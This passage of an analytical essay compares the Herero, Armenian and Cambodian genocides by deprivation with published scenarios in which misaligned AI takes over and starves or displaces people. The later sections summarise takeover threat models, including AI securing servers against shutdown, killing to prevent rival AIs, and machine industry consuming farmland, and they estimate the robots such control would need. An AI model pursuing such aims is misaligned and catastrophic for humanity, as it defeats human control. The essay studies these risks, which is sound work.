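Grawe notes that the historian Brigitte Lau called Trotha's order of 2 October merely an attempt at psychological warfare. That might explain a proclamation addressed to the Herero, but not the letter of 4 October, which was not meant for them and in which Trotha told his superiors in Berlin that the nation must be destroyed. Lau also argued that the German army was much weaker than its official history suggested. Zimmerer agrees, but says she was wrong to think this ruled out genocide, since an army need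 not be all-powerful to commit one.

The Ottoman government said that it was resettling the Armenians in Zor and neighbouring areas. The best argument for taking this seriously is that the state also treated settlers badly when it wanted to keep them, so it might have let the Armenians starve through incompetence. In the 1860s it sent Chechen refugees to Ras al-Ayn to strengthen its hold on the region, and most of them died of disease, as Kaiser recounts. After the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 it again failed to provide properly for Muslim refugees.

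The Ottoman records that Kaiser uses show that the government chose whom to deprive. It took the Armenians' livestock, seed, tools and even kitchenware, in theory to supply Muslim refugees. Suad, the governor of Zor, took the settlement plan seriously enough to request money for churches, but the Interior Ministry refused to give him seed and draught animals to replace what the Armenians had lost.

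The ministry also knew that the plan was failing. In July 1915 Suad and the governor of Aleppo warned that they could not provide for 3,000 women and children on their way. They suggested sending the group to larger Syrian cities, where they might find work. At about the same time, Cemal allowed an Armenian priest and a pharmacist to travel from Aleppo to help the deportees in Zor, and the central authorities responded by investigating them for it. Incompetence could explain a shortage of tents, but it does not explain this response.

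Khmer Rouge leaders gave conflicting denials. Ieng Thirith, the former social affairs minister, said that the regime had given people enough food and that the Vietnamese had caused a famine after driving it out. In his last published interview, in 1997, Pol Pot said that there had been rice but that Vietnamese agents had kept it from the population. Nuon Chea, his deputy, said that people had died from "starvation and disease only", apparently believing that this cleared him. DeFalco, who quotes these statements, adds that leaders also blamed drought, bad harvests and the excessive power of local officials. Pol Pot's admission that the country had rice undermines the explanation of bad harvests.

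While the party was in power, it usually blamed the hunger on sabotage. In October 1977 its magazine accused "bad class elements" of running cooperatives that had no rice to eat. This makes it harder for the leaders to plead ignorance, since they must have known about the hunger to blame saboteurs for it. Former local officials blame the leaders' quotas and purges, with some justification. The leaders can reply that subordinates sent them false reports, but they share responsibility for those reports because they killed people who brought them bad news.

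After the regime fell, Ieng Thirith and Khieu Samphan accused the new government of using "famine as a weapon" against Cambodians. They evidently understood that withholding food could be a crime.

### Hull and Zimmerer on Trotha's intent

The historians Isabel Hull and Jürgen Zimmerer both regard the campaign against the Herero as genocide, but they disagree about what led to it. Hull's *Absolute Destruction* (2005) explains the genocide mainly through the habits of the German army. Its officers sought a single annihilating victory, neglected supplies and responded to failure with more violence instead of negotiation. When the battle at the Waterberg did not bring that victory, they pursued the Herero until the pursuit broke down for lack of food and water. Trotha's October order then turned what was already happening into policy. On this view, an army with these habits could come to exterminate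 a people step by step, even if Trotha had not arrived with a plan to do so.

Zimmerer objects that this leaves out what Trotha believed. Trotha expected a "race war" and, according to Zimmerer, knew before he landed how the campaign would end, even if he did not yet know how he would fight it. Zimmerer considers the failed battle and the hostile terrain secondary. As evidence he cites an order Trotha issued on board ship in June 1904, which allowed officers to shoot armed rebels without trial, and Trotha's argument with Leutwein, before the battle, about Herero labour.

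This evidence shows that Trotha was ruthless and saw no use for the Herero, but not that he had already decided to kill them all. The June order concerned people caught in acts of rebellion, and it threatened soldiers with severe punishment if they used violence on their own initiative. Zimmerer quotes Trotha's boast that he would annihilate rebellious tribes with "rivers of blood", but it comes from a letter of 5 November 1904, almost three months after the battle. In his diary, Trotha treated the Herero's escape as the failure of his plan. Zimmerer also says that newer archival finds show that the genocidal policy began independently of military setbacks.

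Some of the evidence for Hull's view dates from before Trotha reached the colony in June 1904. That March, the Social Democrat August Bebel read out soldiers' letters in the German parliament, and one of them, which Grawe quotes in his notes, reported an order to take no prisoners. Zimmerer himself describes how German forces in East Africa burned villages and crops in the 1890s and seized livestock and food supplies in the Maji Maji war of 1905–07. Destroying what people lived on was already an established method. But racism probably helped make it acceptable in the colonies in the first place, so the fact that it was routine does not rule out ideology.

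An order or diary entry from before 11 August would strongly support Zimmerer's account if it provided for the deaths of women and children whatever the outcome of the battle. So would an early plan to occupy the edge of the desert. Preparations to guard and feed tens of thousands of prisoners would support Hull's account, as would cases in which commanders who did not share Trotha's views acted as he did once their supplies ran out. For now, Hull's account better explains why the Germans came to rely on thirst, while Zimmerer's better explains why Trotha saw so little reason to stop.

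The dispute has limited bearing on the question of genocide, because the Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy the group but does not require that intent to exist before the first battle. Trotha stated his intent in a letter written while his troops controlled the water sources. The letter also mentions expulsion as an alternative. Zimmerer concedes that expulsion alone would not have been genocide, so his case depends on where the Herero would have had to go.

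Bachmann applies a stricter test, taken from the judgments of international criminal tribunals. He complains that many historians infer genocide from the number of dead, or from a strategy that did not spare civilians, without using the legal definition. He titles his chapter on the Herero war "The genocide that did not take place" and the next one, on the Nama war, the camps and the deportations, "The genocide that did take place". Most historians, however, classify the Herero campaign as genocide. Bachmann admits that it is unfair to judge the officers of 1904 by norms they could not have known.

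### How the Cambodian tribunal ruled

No court ever tried Trotha, but the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), a Cambodian–UN tribunal, tried the Khmer Rouge leaders Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan twice. Case 002/01 dealt mainly with the evacuation of Phnom Penh and later forced transfers, and Case 002/02 with cooperatives, worksites, prisons and the persecution of particular groups.

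In 2014 the trial judges in the first case convicted both men of extermination, the crime against humanity of killing on a large scale, for deaths during the evacuation and the transfers. The appeal judges changed this to murder, according to the ECCC's *Summary of the Supreme Court Chamber Appeal Judgement* (2016). They ruled that extermination requires direct intent to kill on a large scale. For murder, it is enough that perpetrators realise people may die and go ahead anyway, a state of mind that lawyers call *dolus eventualis*.

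The appeal judges also required proof beyond reasonable doubt of individual killings. An estimated 2,000 to 3,000 people died during the evacuation of Phnom Penh, according to the International Crimes Database's *Case 002/01*. The judges considered only a relatively small number of these deaths proven and refused to extrapolate from them. They rejected the defence's argument that many evacuees would have died anyway, on the principle that a wrongdoer must take his victims as he finds them, so someone who forces a sick man onto the road cannot use the man's illness as a defence.

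The finding of extermination stood for Tuol Po Chrey, where Khmer Rouge forces had executed at least 250 soldiers and officials of the old government. In both cases, the mass executions ultimately counted as extermination and the deaths from hunger and exhaustion as murder.

| Deaths | Main causes | Final finding |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation of Phnom Penh, 1975 | Shooting, exhaustion, illness | Murder |
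| Forced transfers, 1975–77 | Hunger, thirst, illness | Murder |
| Cooperatives and worksites | Hunger, overwork, illness, some executions | Murder |
| Tuol Po Chrey, 1975 | Execution | Extermination |
| Cham, 1977–78 | Execution | Extermination |
| Vietnamese, 1977–78 | Execution and other killings | Extermination and genocide |

The charges in Case 002/02 included extermination at the cooperatives and worksites. According to the ECCC's *Summary of Judgement Case 002/02* (2018), the trial judges did not find extermination there, but they did find murder. In Tram Kak, the district that had won a flag for meeting its rice targets, people had died of hunger, overwork and poor medical care.

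Khieu Samphan argued on appeal that factors beyond the authorities' control had contributed to the shortages. The judges accepted that such factors might have played a part, according to the excerpts in *Case 002/02 Against Khieu Samphan (E.C.C.C. Sup. Ct. Chamber)* (Ciorciari, 2023). But they reasoned that the authorities had kept the conditions in place after the effects became obvious, and so either knew that people would probably die or accepted that they might. The judges added that even a shortage entirely outside the regime's control would not explain deaths from overwork.

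The trial judges had convicted Khieu Samphan only of aiding and abetting the murders at several worksites and prisons where people died from the conditions. The appeal judges instead held him responsible as a participant in a common criminal plan, even though his contributions could look like ordinary political work, such as giving speeches.

They did overturn his conviction for the death of a prisoner called Touch, who had reportedly died of the conditions in Phnom Kraol prison. The cause of his death was harder to prove than starvation across a whole district, because the only direct evidence was a written statement by a witness who had died before the defence could question her.

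The trial judges convicted the Khmer Rouge leaders Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan of genocide against the Vietnamese, and Nuon Chea also of genocide against the Cham. Nuon Chea died in 2019, before his appeal could be heard, so Khieu Samphan's conviction is the tribunal's only final one for genocide. For both groups, the charge was genocide by killing, not under the conditions-of-life clause. Most of the people who starved were Khmer, and the genocide verdicts did not cover their deaths. Ciorciari notes that some observers found this at odds with the common understanding of the Cambodian genocide.

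### Prosecuting a famine

DeFalco argues that existing international criminal law can deal with famine, and that prosecutors have neglected it. He thinks prosecutors do not have to show that leaders wanted people to starve when they drew up their policies. Famine kills over months or years, so prosecutors can ask what the leaders knew at each stage.

In 1975 the Khmer Rouge leaders may have been merely negligent or reckless. The historian Ben Kiernan estimates that between 2,982 and 5,017 people starved to death in 1976 in one village in the Northwest, Preah Net Preah. Some senior party members reportedly asked for a change of policy. After a bad harvest, Hu Nim, the propaganda minister, is said to have suggested bringing back money to give peasants a reason to grow more. According to a defector, he also asked the party to have mercy on the people. Security officers arrested him in April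 1977 and later executed him. DeFalco concludes that the leaders eventually knew their policies were starving thousands of people and continued them anyway. He thinks the evidence could prove this beyond reasonable doubt.

The tribunal's murder convictions largely support him, since the judges did not need a new crime to punish deaths from hunger. But they also show how hard it is to prove a graver crime than murder when the perpetrators accepted the deaths without aiming to cause them.

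The International Criminal Court might be stricter still. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, includes depriving people of food and medicine in its definition of extermination, but only if the perpetrator calculates that this will destroy part of a population. As the Cambodian judges acknowledged, the court does not accept *dolus eventualis* for murder either. Its prosecutors must generally show that the accused meant to cause the deaths or knew that they would follow in the ordinary course of events. DeFalco's approach would be especially useful there, because leaders who know that a policy has already starved thousands have little reason to expect that it will stop causing deaths.

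### Official positions today

In May 2021 the German government announced that it would call the killing of the Herero and Nama genocide "from today's perspective", a wording that let it avoid accepting legal liability. It offered Namibia 1.1 billion euros over thirty years but would not call the money reparations. Many Herero and Nama representatives rejected the agreement, partly because the two governments had negotiated it largely without them. The governments had still not signed it in May 2025, when Namibia held its first national day of remembrance for the genocide. Turkey still denies that the destruction of the Armenians was genocide, although more than thirty other states recognise it as such. In Cambodia, denying the crimes of the Khmer Rouge is a crime, and a 2025 law raised the maximum sentence to five years in prison.

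## Published scenarios in which AI deprives people of food or habitat

No AI system has driven a population off its land or cut it off from food, so everything written about AI doing so is conjecture. Several researchers have tried to work out how AI could cause mass death, and in many of their scenarios people die because they lose food, water or a habitable climate.

The scenarios are of three kinds. An AI system might deliberately kill or deprive people to gain or keep power. Machine industry might make the Earth uninhabitable as a by-product. Or people might no longer be able to afford food and land in an economy that doesn't need their work. The first two kinds mostly assume an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over human affairs. The third could happen while governments, courts and markets were still working.

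### Killing to gain or keep power

In the essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an AI with no concern for people would have a practical reason to kill them. People who had just built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could build another that might threaten the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch them all to prevent this.

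Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, disagrees in the discussion below the essay. He thinks a very powerful AI could very easily make itself safe from people. A weaker one might have to carry out threats to make people back down, or might have no reliable way to protect itself from people except killing them. If several AI systems were fighting each other, one of them might also seize resources that people needed, because being a few days faster could decide the war. On this view, the most dangerous time is when AI systems are strong enough to try to take power but too weak to win easily.

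Few of these scenarios specify that people would die of hunger or thirst. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a summary of the debate, lists attacks on infrastructure among the possible dangers, along with biological and chemical weapons. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine a world war between people who accept AI rule and people who reject it. (By "omnicide" they mean the killing of all or almost all humans.) A long failure of infrastructure would deprive people of food and water, but none of these writers argues that an AI would prefer this to other ways of killing. Deprivation matters far more in the scenarios about industry and prices.

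### Habitat destroyed by machine industry

A fast-growing robot economy would need energy, raw materials and a way to get rid of waste heat. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky give examples in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI might boil off the oceans to cool its computers, turn the Earth's matter into space probes, or surround the Sun with solar collectors. The collectors would let little sunlight reach the Earth, so crops would die even though the AI was not hostile to people.

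Soares's essay also mentions the energy an AI could get by burning plants and animals. He recalls, from a calculation he had not done for years, that this would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. Christiano calls that a rounding error and finds it more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would ruin the climate. Heat and pollution from an industry that kept growing do seem a likelier cause of harm than burning the biosphere for energy.

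Critch and Tsimerman describe AI systems that build a robot workforce and then harvest the biosphere, including people, for fuel and building materials. They class this as intentional killing, although the AI's goal is to obtain the materials, so the line between deliberate killing and killing as a by-product is not always clear.

### An economy that no longer needs people

Another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios involves no plan to kill anyone. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and some countries later give them legal rights. In 2030 they begin to join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do almost all paid work, buy most of what the economy produces and outnumber human voters. In one region after another, farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other machine infrastructure. People protest, but they have no economic or political power,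 and the machines kill those who rebel. Within a few years after farming ends, most of the remaining people have starved or died of other side effects of the machine economy.

The scenario's dates look early. In it, robots soon make up about 2 per cent of the humanoid figures in big cities, which would mean some 160,000 in a city of 8 million people. The scenario also requires governments to give robots political rights and then leave farmland unprotected. A law reserving land for food would interrupt it if people passed the law while they could still enforce it.

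*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Critch and David Krueger, describes corporations without human workers that mine their own raw materials and trade mainly with each other. People would then have nothing to offer in return for clean air or food. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, describes this process in more detail. It distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, because other customers paid more.

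People could get richer and still lose access to land. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the human share of income falls from 100 to 2 per cent, so that people's total income doubles. Robots can make more clothes and films but cannot easily make more land, so the price of land might also rise a hundredfold. People's income would then buy only a fiftieth as much land as before.

In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), automation raises the price of land only if people end up spending less in total on the automated goods. Suppose a household spends 100 dollars a month on these goods and their price halves. If it then buys one and a half times as much, it spends 75 dollars and has 25 more to bid for land, so rents rise. If it buys three times as much, it spends 150 dollars and has 50 less for land, so rents fall. Each person's access to land in the model is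 a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of ownership, so someone with neither gets no land, whichever way rents move.

Most people's purchasing power comes from wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy in which wages first rise with automation, because the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, and then fall once too few such tasks remain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate by Matthew Barnett that wages have roughly a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within a century.

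Wages below subsistence would not by themselves starve anyone who had savings, shares or a state pension. Children and retired people already live without wages. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that a state living on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to do so. This is a weakness in relying on redistribution, but a state could neglect its citizens badly without letting nearly all of them starve.

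There is a small precedent for machines competing with people for crops. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) notes that biofuels contributed to recent famines, when demand for fuel helped make food unaffordable for poor people. Only a minority of people went hungry, however, and the buyers of the fuel were other people.

### How Greenblatt estimates the deaths

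In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of the people now alive would die, and there would be about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. The figure of one half is an average over outcomes that range from everyone dying to almost everyone surviving.

| Cause of death | Chance that a high fraction of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
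|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| AI wants to kill or drastically alter people | 8% | 4% | not given |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | not given | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | not given | about 25% | about 50% |

For industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts from the claim that an all-powerful AI with no reason to spare people would end up killing them all. He guesses there is an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep them alive. He puts the chance that a slight reason would not be enough at 20 per cent, then lowers it to 15 because the AI might care about people much more than that. Multiplying the 85 per cent chance that the AI has a reason by the 85 per cent chance that the reason is enough gives a 72 per cent chance that most people survive the expansion, and so a 28 per cent chance that they do not. He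 rounds this down to about 25 per cent because some AI systems might not want to expand quickly.

The three extinction figures add up to 24 per cent, close to his total of 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he thinks about 35 per cent of people die on average, which adds another 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

Every input is a judgment, because no AI takeover has ever happened. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic "very speculative". In a comment on Soares's essay, he gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover. He reduced this to about a third after more thought, and later to perhaps 20 per cent. He thinks the exact figure should hardly affect what anyone does, because a takeover would be terrible even if most people survived it.

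The result depends most on the 85 per cent chance that an AI would care at least a little about people. One reader of the notes put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With Greenblatt's original 20 per cent chance that slight concern would not be enough, the chance that industry kills a high fraction of people rises to about 90 per cent.

The overall likelihood of these outcomes also depends on the chance of a takeover, which Greenblatt's estimates do not include. Axios collected experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe, including 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei and 99.99 per cent from Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10 to 20 per cent, said that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Multiplying these probabilities by Greenblatt's figures would be a mistake, because some of the experts mean extinction and others mean a loss of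 control that people might survive.

### Whether slight concern would save people

Greenblatt, Christiano and Soares all think that a powerful AI with no concern for people, and nothing to gain by sparing them, would probably kill them. They also largely agree that sparing people would hold the AI back only slightly. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay the AI's industry by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. Christiano estimates between a billionth and a trillionth. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about 100 dollars a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment or on respecting gods they don't believe in. He finds it hard to be confident that an AI would not care even that much about the civilisation that created it.

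Yudkowsky answers that agents often refuse to give up even a tiny share of their resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he calculates that an AI would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output by leaving Earth its sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would not hand over. Yudkowsky and Soares add that 8 billion people need about 100 watts each to live, or 800 gigawatts in total, and that an AI would spend this power on people only if it preferred that to every other use of it.

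The comparison with Arnault is weaker than it looks, because he would probably refuse a stranger who asked him for 77 dollars but would surely pay that much to avoid killing the stranger. It still shows that a low price is not enough if someone has no wish to pay it.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the better argument that an AI's concern for humans would have to be of exactly the right kind. An AI that liked having people around might also want to alter them, much as a conservationist might like to rid nature of its cruellest parasites. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares accepted that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he does not count an altered copy of humanity as survival. Greenblatt also counts drastic changes without consent as death, but thinks them unlikely. The two sides therefore disagree more about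 what an AI's interest in people would lead it to do than about whether it would have any. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares still consider it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone".

Greenblatt describes several situations in which slight concern would not be enough. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay. An AI with a great many aims might never act on such a small one. If several AI systems were racing to expand and could not agree to slow down, any that stopped to protect farmland might fall behind. And the way to keep people alive that used the fewest resources might be to put them in a shelter, where they would depend on the AI for all their food, while industry destroyed the oceans and the biosphere outside.

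*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people will most likely survive but without power, because keeping them alive would take so few resources. In that scenario, the danger of mass death is greatest before AI systems have an overwhelming advantage.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse the arguments of guests on a popular podcast. They found that disputes about existential risk came mainly from different beliefs about causes and the future, and much less from different values. The dispute over slight concern fits this pattern, since everyone in it wants people to live. So research on how training shapes an AI's preferences could, in principle, narrow the disagreement. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the behaviour of present systems reveals much about a far more capable one with many more options. Christiano is probably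 right that preferences form in messy ways, which is a good reason to doubt that extinction is nearly certain but a poor basis for a figure as high as 85 per cent.

### RAND's study and AI's dependence on people

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, led a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. His team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* how the team tested this hypothesis on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

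The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It could not rule out extinction through a pandemic or extreme warming, but Vermeer writes that every such scenario would be "immensely challenging to carry out" and that none could happen by accident. Killing 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep working after society had collapsed. According to The Sociable, the team also found that AI could cause considerable devastation short of extinction if people gave it enough access and authority.

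RAND's finding conflicts less with Greenblatt's estimates than it seems to, because Vermeer's team studied whether an AI could kill everyone in three particular ways, while Greenblatt considers what happens once AI systems already hold all the power. The spread of machine industry over farmland was not one of the three threats, so RAND's conclusion that extinction could not happen by accident does not cover it. An AI could also starve billions of people without causing extinction by RAND's standard.

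Vermeer's last condition, that the AI must be able to carry on without people, raises the strongest objection to any scenario set in the near future. Computers need electricity, replacement chips and repairs, and people still run the power stations, factories and mines that supply them. An AI that deliberately starved people on a large scale would therefore soon stop running, unless robots could do all of this work.

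Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios meet this condition. In both of those described above, machines take over the economy before people lose their habitat. Dependence therefore protects people only while the machines need them, and every advance in robotics shortens that time. It does not protect them from an AI system that underestimates how much it needs people, which could do terrible damage before it broke down.

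Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation that has come to depend on a harmful AI system may have the legal right and the physical means to switch it off, but no other way to run its hospital or deliver its goods. Switching the system off would be easier if the organisation had working alternatives and staff who still knew how to do the job.

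### From disaster to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki analyse what would have to happen for a local disruption to end humanity. AI might contribute to the initial failure through an error, misuse or misaligned behaviour. The failure would then have to spread to services that depend on the one that failed. For example, communications depend on electricity, transport depends on communications, and food supplies depend on transport. Several services might also fail at once because they share a weakness.

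A disruption can also hamper the response to it. If communications fail, for example, emergency services coordinate badly and repairs take longer, which prolongs the failure. A society may still have equipment and experts but be unable to get them to the people who need them. If nobody contains the damage, it may become a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole. Predicting extinction would also require explaining why no group of people anywhere could survive.

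This last step is especially hard to explain when people die because food distribution collapses. Billions could die, but some communities grow or catch most of their own food and rely little on electricity or distant suppliers. Even where famine was severe, some people would probably find food once the disruption eased, as many Cambodians did in 1979.

Sienicki and Sienicki write the existential risk that comes through such a catastrophe as

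risk = chance of catastrophe × (1 − chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards)

They use "permanent loss" to mean extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They give no numbers. For example, if a catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance of happening and humanity then had a 98 per cent chance of avoiding permanent loss, the risk of permanent loss would be 0.2 per cent. Food stores or independent communications could lower that risk further even if they didn't make the catastrophe less likely.

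They add a separate term for permanent losses that happen without any such catastrophe, which could cover the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues. If food became a little less affordable each year, there might be no single disaster to recover from, and people would have less and less money and political power to reverse the trend.

Recovery would also be much less likely after an AI takeover than after a power failure or an epidemic, which eventually passes and lets survivors rebuild. AI systems that held all the power could keep expanding their industry for centuries, and even remote communities that survived the takeover might eventually lose their land to it.

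## What carries over from the genocides to AI, and what does not

In each of the three genocides, the perpetrators had power over their victims before the mass deaths began. In most AI takeover scenarios, people also lose control before they die. The historical cases are therefore a poor guide to how an AI system might gain power, but they are more useful for working out what it would need to kill by deprivation.

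### Control of territory

The perpetrators controlled the land where their victims could have found food and water. Where they did not control it, as in Dersim or in Cambodia after the Vietnamese invasion, many people managed to eat. An AI system starts with no land under its control, and it runs on computers in buildings that people own, in countries with police and armies.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, tries to solve this problem in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines a very large number of AI systems, each about as capable as a skilled person, working together against humanity. People could attack or switch off the sites with most of the servers, so he thinks the systems would first need property where their servers were safe from shutdown. They might get it through human allies or a deal with a government, and then grow strong enough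 that people hesitated to attack them.

So even in this scenario, the AI systems need territory. But Trotha's troops stood between the Herero and the wells, whereas AI systems that held only a defended headquarters full of servers would not block anyone's access to food.

AI systems could gain the power to deprive people of food without a conquest if people had already put them in charge of supplying it. The Khmer Rouge controlled what families ate largely through storehouses and kitchens. But they still needed armed men, because hungry people will break into an unguarded storehouse.

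### Exits

The Herero needed somewhere to flee, such as Bechuanaland, because the Omaheke had so little water. People would have nowhere to flee from an AI system that controlled the whole planet, but most people today already live where there is fresh water and where food grows. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations are widely dispersed and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. A cordon around all of them would need guards at nearly every river, field and fishing ground on Earth.

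People in large cities are more exposed because their food comes from elsewhere. Early in 1975, for example, Phnom Penh depended on food that American planes flew in. City dwellers who lost their supplies could walk to the countryside, but there might not be enough food there for all of them.

### Victims who have not been defeated

People in 2026 have armies, and no AI system has disarmed them. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) argues in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that an AI system that used force would risk retaliation. People would fight back with the help of the AI systems they still controlled, and if several systems were competing for power, people could ally with some against others. An AI system seeking people's labour, or safety from them, might therefore do better by trading with them than by using force.

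Bales adds that only a fairly narrow range of systems would have both the ability and a motive to force people to obey. A weak system could not do it, and a very strong one would have little to fear from people and little use for their work. This is a good argument against expecting deliberate subjugation, but it is less reassuring about the machine industry in the previous section's scenarios, which could ruin farmland without anyone wanting to control the farmers. Bales acknowledges that a far more capable system might change the world in dangerous ways.

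Victims can also be helpless without having lost a battle, as the Armenians were after the army had conscripted so many of their men. People who relied on AI systems to run their defences could likewise be in a weak position before they knew there was a conflict.

### Help from outside

Armenians got money from abroad, and Vietnamese troops ended Khmer Rouge rule. If an AI takeover reached every country at once, there would be no outside country to send aid or troops. In that respect, people might be worse off than the victims of the genocides. If the takeover reached only some countries, the others could still help.

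Other AI systems might help too. Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power among them would protect people, because they might all cooperate against humanity, but Bales thinks some might side with people. Nobody has been able to observe which happens, since no group of AI systems has ever had the chance to take over the world together.

### Armed machines in 2026

Armed robots can already do some of the work of Trotha's sentries. In the war in Ukraine, a ground robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, and three Russian soldiers surrendered to another robot. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack in which operators used three aerial drones and two armed ground robots to kill five Russian soldiers, with none of their own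 troops on the spot. But when Ukraine sent 28 armed robots to attack Russian lines without soldiers, Russian drones defeated them, Axe (2026) reported in November in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*.

People still operate nearly all of these machines. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) cites an estimate by the head of a robotics company that at most 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Each additional drone generally needs another operator. By August 2026 Ukraine's ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 missions at the front, but most of those missions were to deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded. In one brigade with its own robot battalion, combat made up only 2 per cent of the tasks.

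RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the robots struggle with obstacles a soldier could climb, and that an enemy can jam their radio links. The robots also need operators, so they don't greatly reduce the number of people an army needs. Armies are still moving towards more autonomy. For example, an internal Pentagon memo has set deadlines for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

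The need for operators protects people only while the operators are human, so it would not protect them from an AI system that could steer the robots itself. Such a system would still need mechanics, factories and drivers to keep the robots running and replace losses. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing two to five ground robots a day.

An AI would also need an enormous number of machines. The Khmer Rouge had about one soldier for every 110 civilians. At that ratio, guarding 8 billion people would take about 73 million soldiers or robots. At the German ratio of roughly one soldier for every ten Herero, it would take 800 million. Karnofsky calculates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI system could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Axe writes that Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. By these figures,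 an AI might have enough copies of itself to control the robots, but there would be nowhere near enough robots.

### Time

Thirst can kill in three days, but German troops had to hold the cordon on the edge of the Omaheke for months. During those months the troops ran short of food, the Nama changed sides and the chief of the General Staff turned against the policy. Hunger kills more slowly than thirst, so if an AI cut off food while its takeover was still in doubt, each week would give people time to find other food, regain control of supplies and organise.

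After a takeover, the delay would no longer help people, because AI systems with their own robots and industry could wait for years. They would also have no one in Schlieffen's position in Berlin to tell them that the operation was costing too much.

### The case for taking the precedents seriously

Deprivation saved the perpetrators the most work when the victims were scattered and hard to reach, as the Herero were in the Omaheke. Eight billion people spread over every continent would be far harder to reach, so an attacker with limited forces who wanted most of them dead would have a stronger reason than Trotha had to withhold what they needed instead of attacking each of them.

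Many people today also depend more on others than the Herero did. A Herero family with cattle took much of its food with it when it moved. A family in a modern city buys almost everything it eats and gets its water through pipes that other people maintain. It can lose both without leaving home, whereas soldiers had to drive the Herero away from their wells.

Machines might also carry out orders that a person would refuse, as Faik Ali refused his in Kütahya. They would not take bribes, as the camp official at Meskeneh did when he sold families a way back to Aleppo. But they would also have no reason to rob deportees, and the gendarmes who robbed the convoys probably starved far more people than bribes saved.

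Refusals were rare in all three genocides, and many people who disliked their orders carried them out anyway. Replacing people with machines would matter mainly because someone could remove every objection much faster. To get rid of Suad in Zor, the Ottoman government had to withhold money from him, promote him to Baghdad and find a harsher successor. A single software update could change the behaviour of every guard robot in a country. Developers could also use an update to make them all refuse such orders, but people's safety would then depend on who controlled the updates.

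### The case against

A scattered population makes deprivation attractive to an attacker but also hard to carry out. Trotha could rely on thirst because the Omaheke had few wells. Most inhabited land is much more like Cambodia, where people lived among rice fields, fish and wild plants. The Khmer Rouge needed supervisors in every cooperative to keep villagers from this food, and people still went out at night to look for it. Cambodia is the closer comparison, at least for farmers and fishermen, and it required the most perpetrators of the three genocides.

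None of the three genocides approached a global scale. The three groups together numbered at most about 10 million people, or roughly one for every 800 people alive today. Each group lived mainly in one country or region, which the perpetrators could largely close off.

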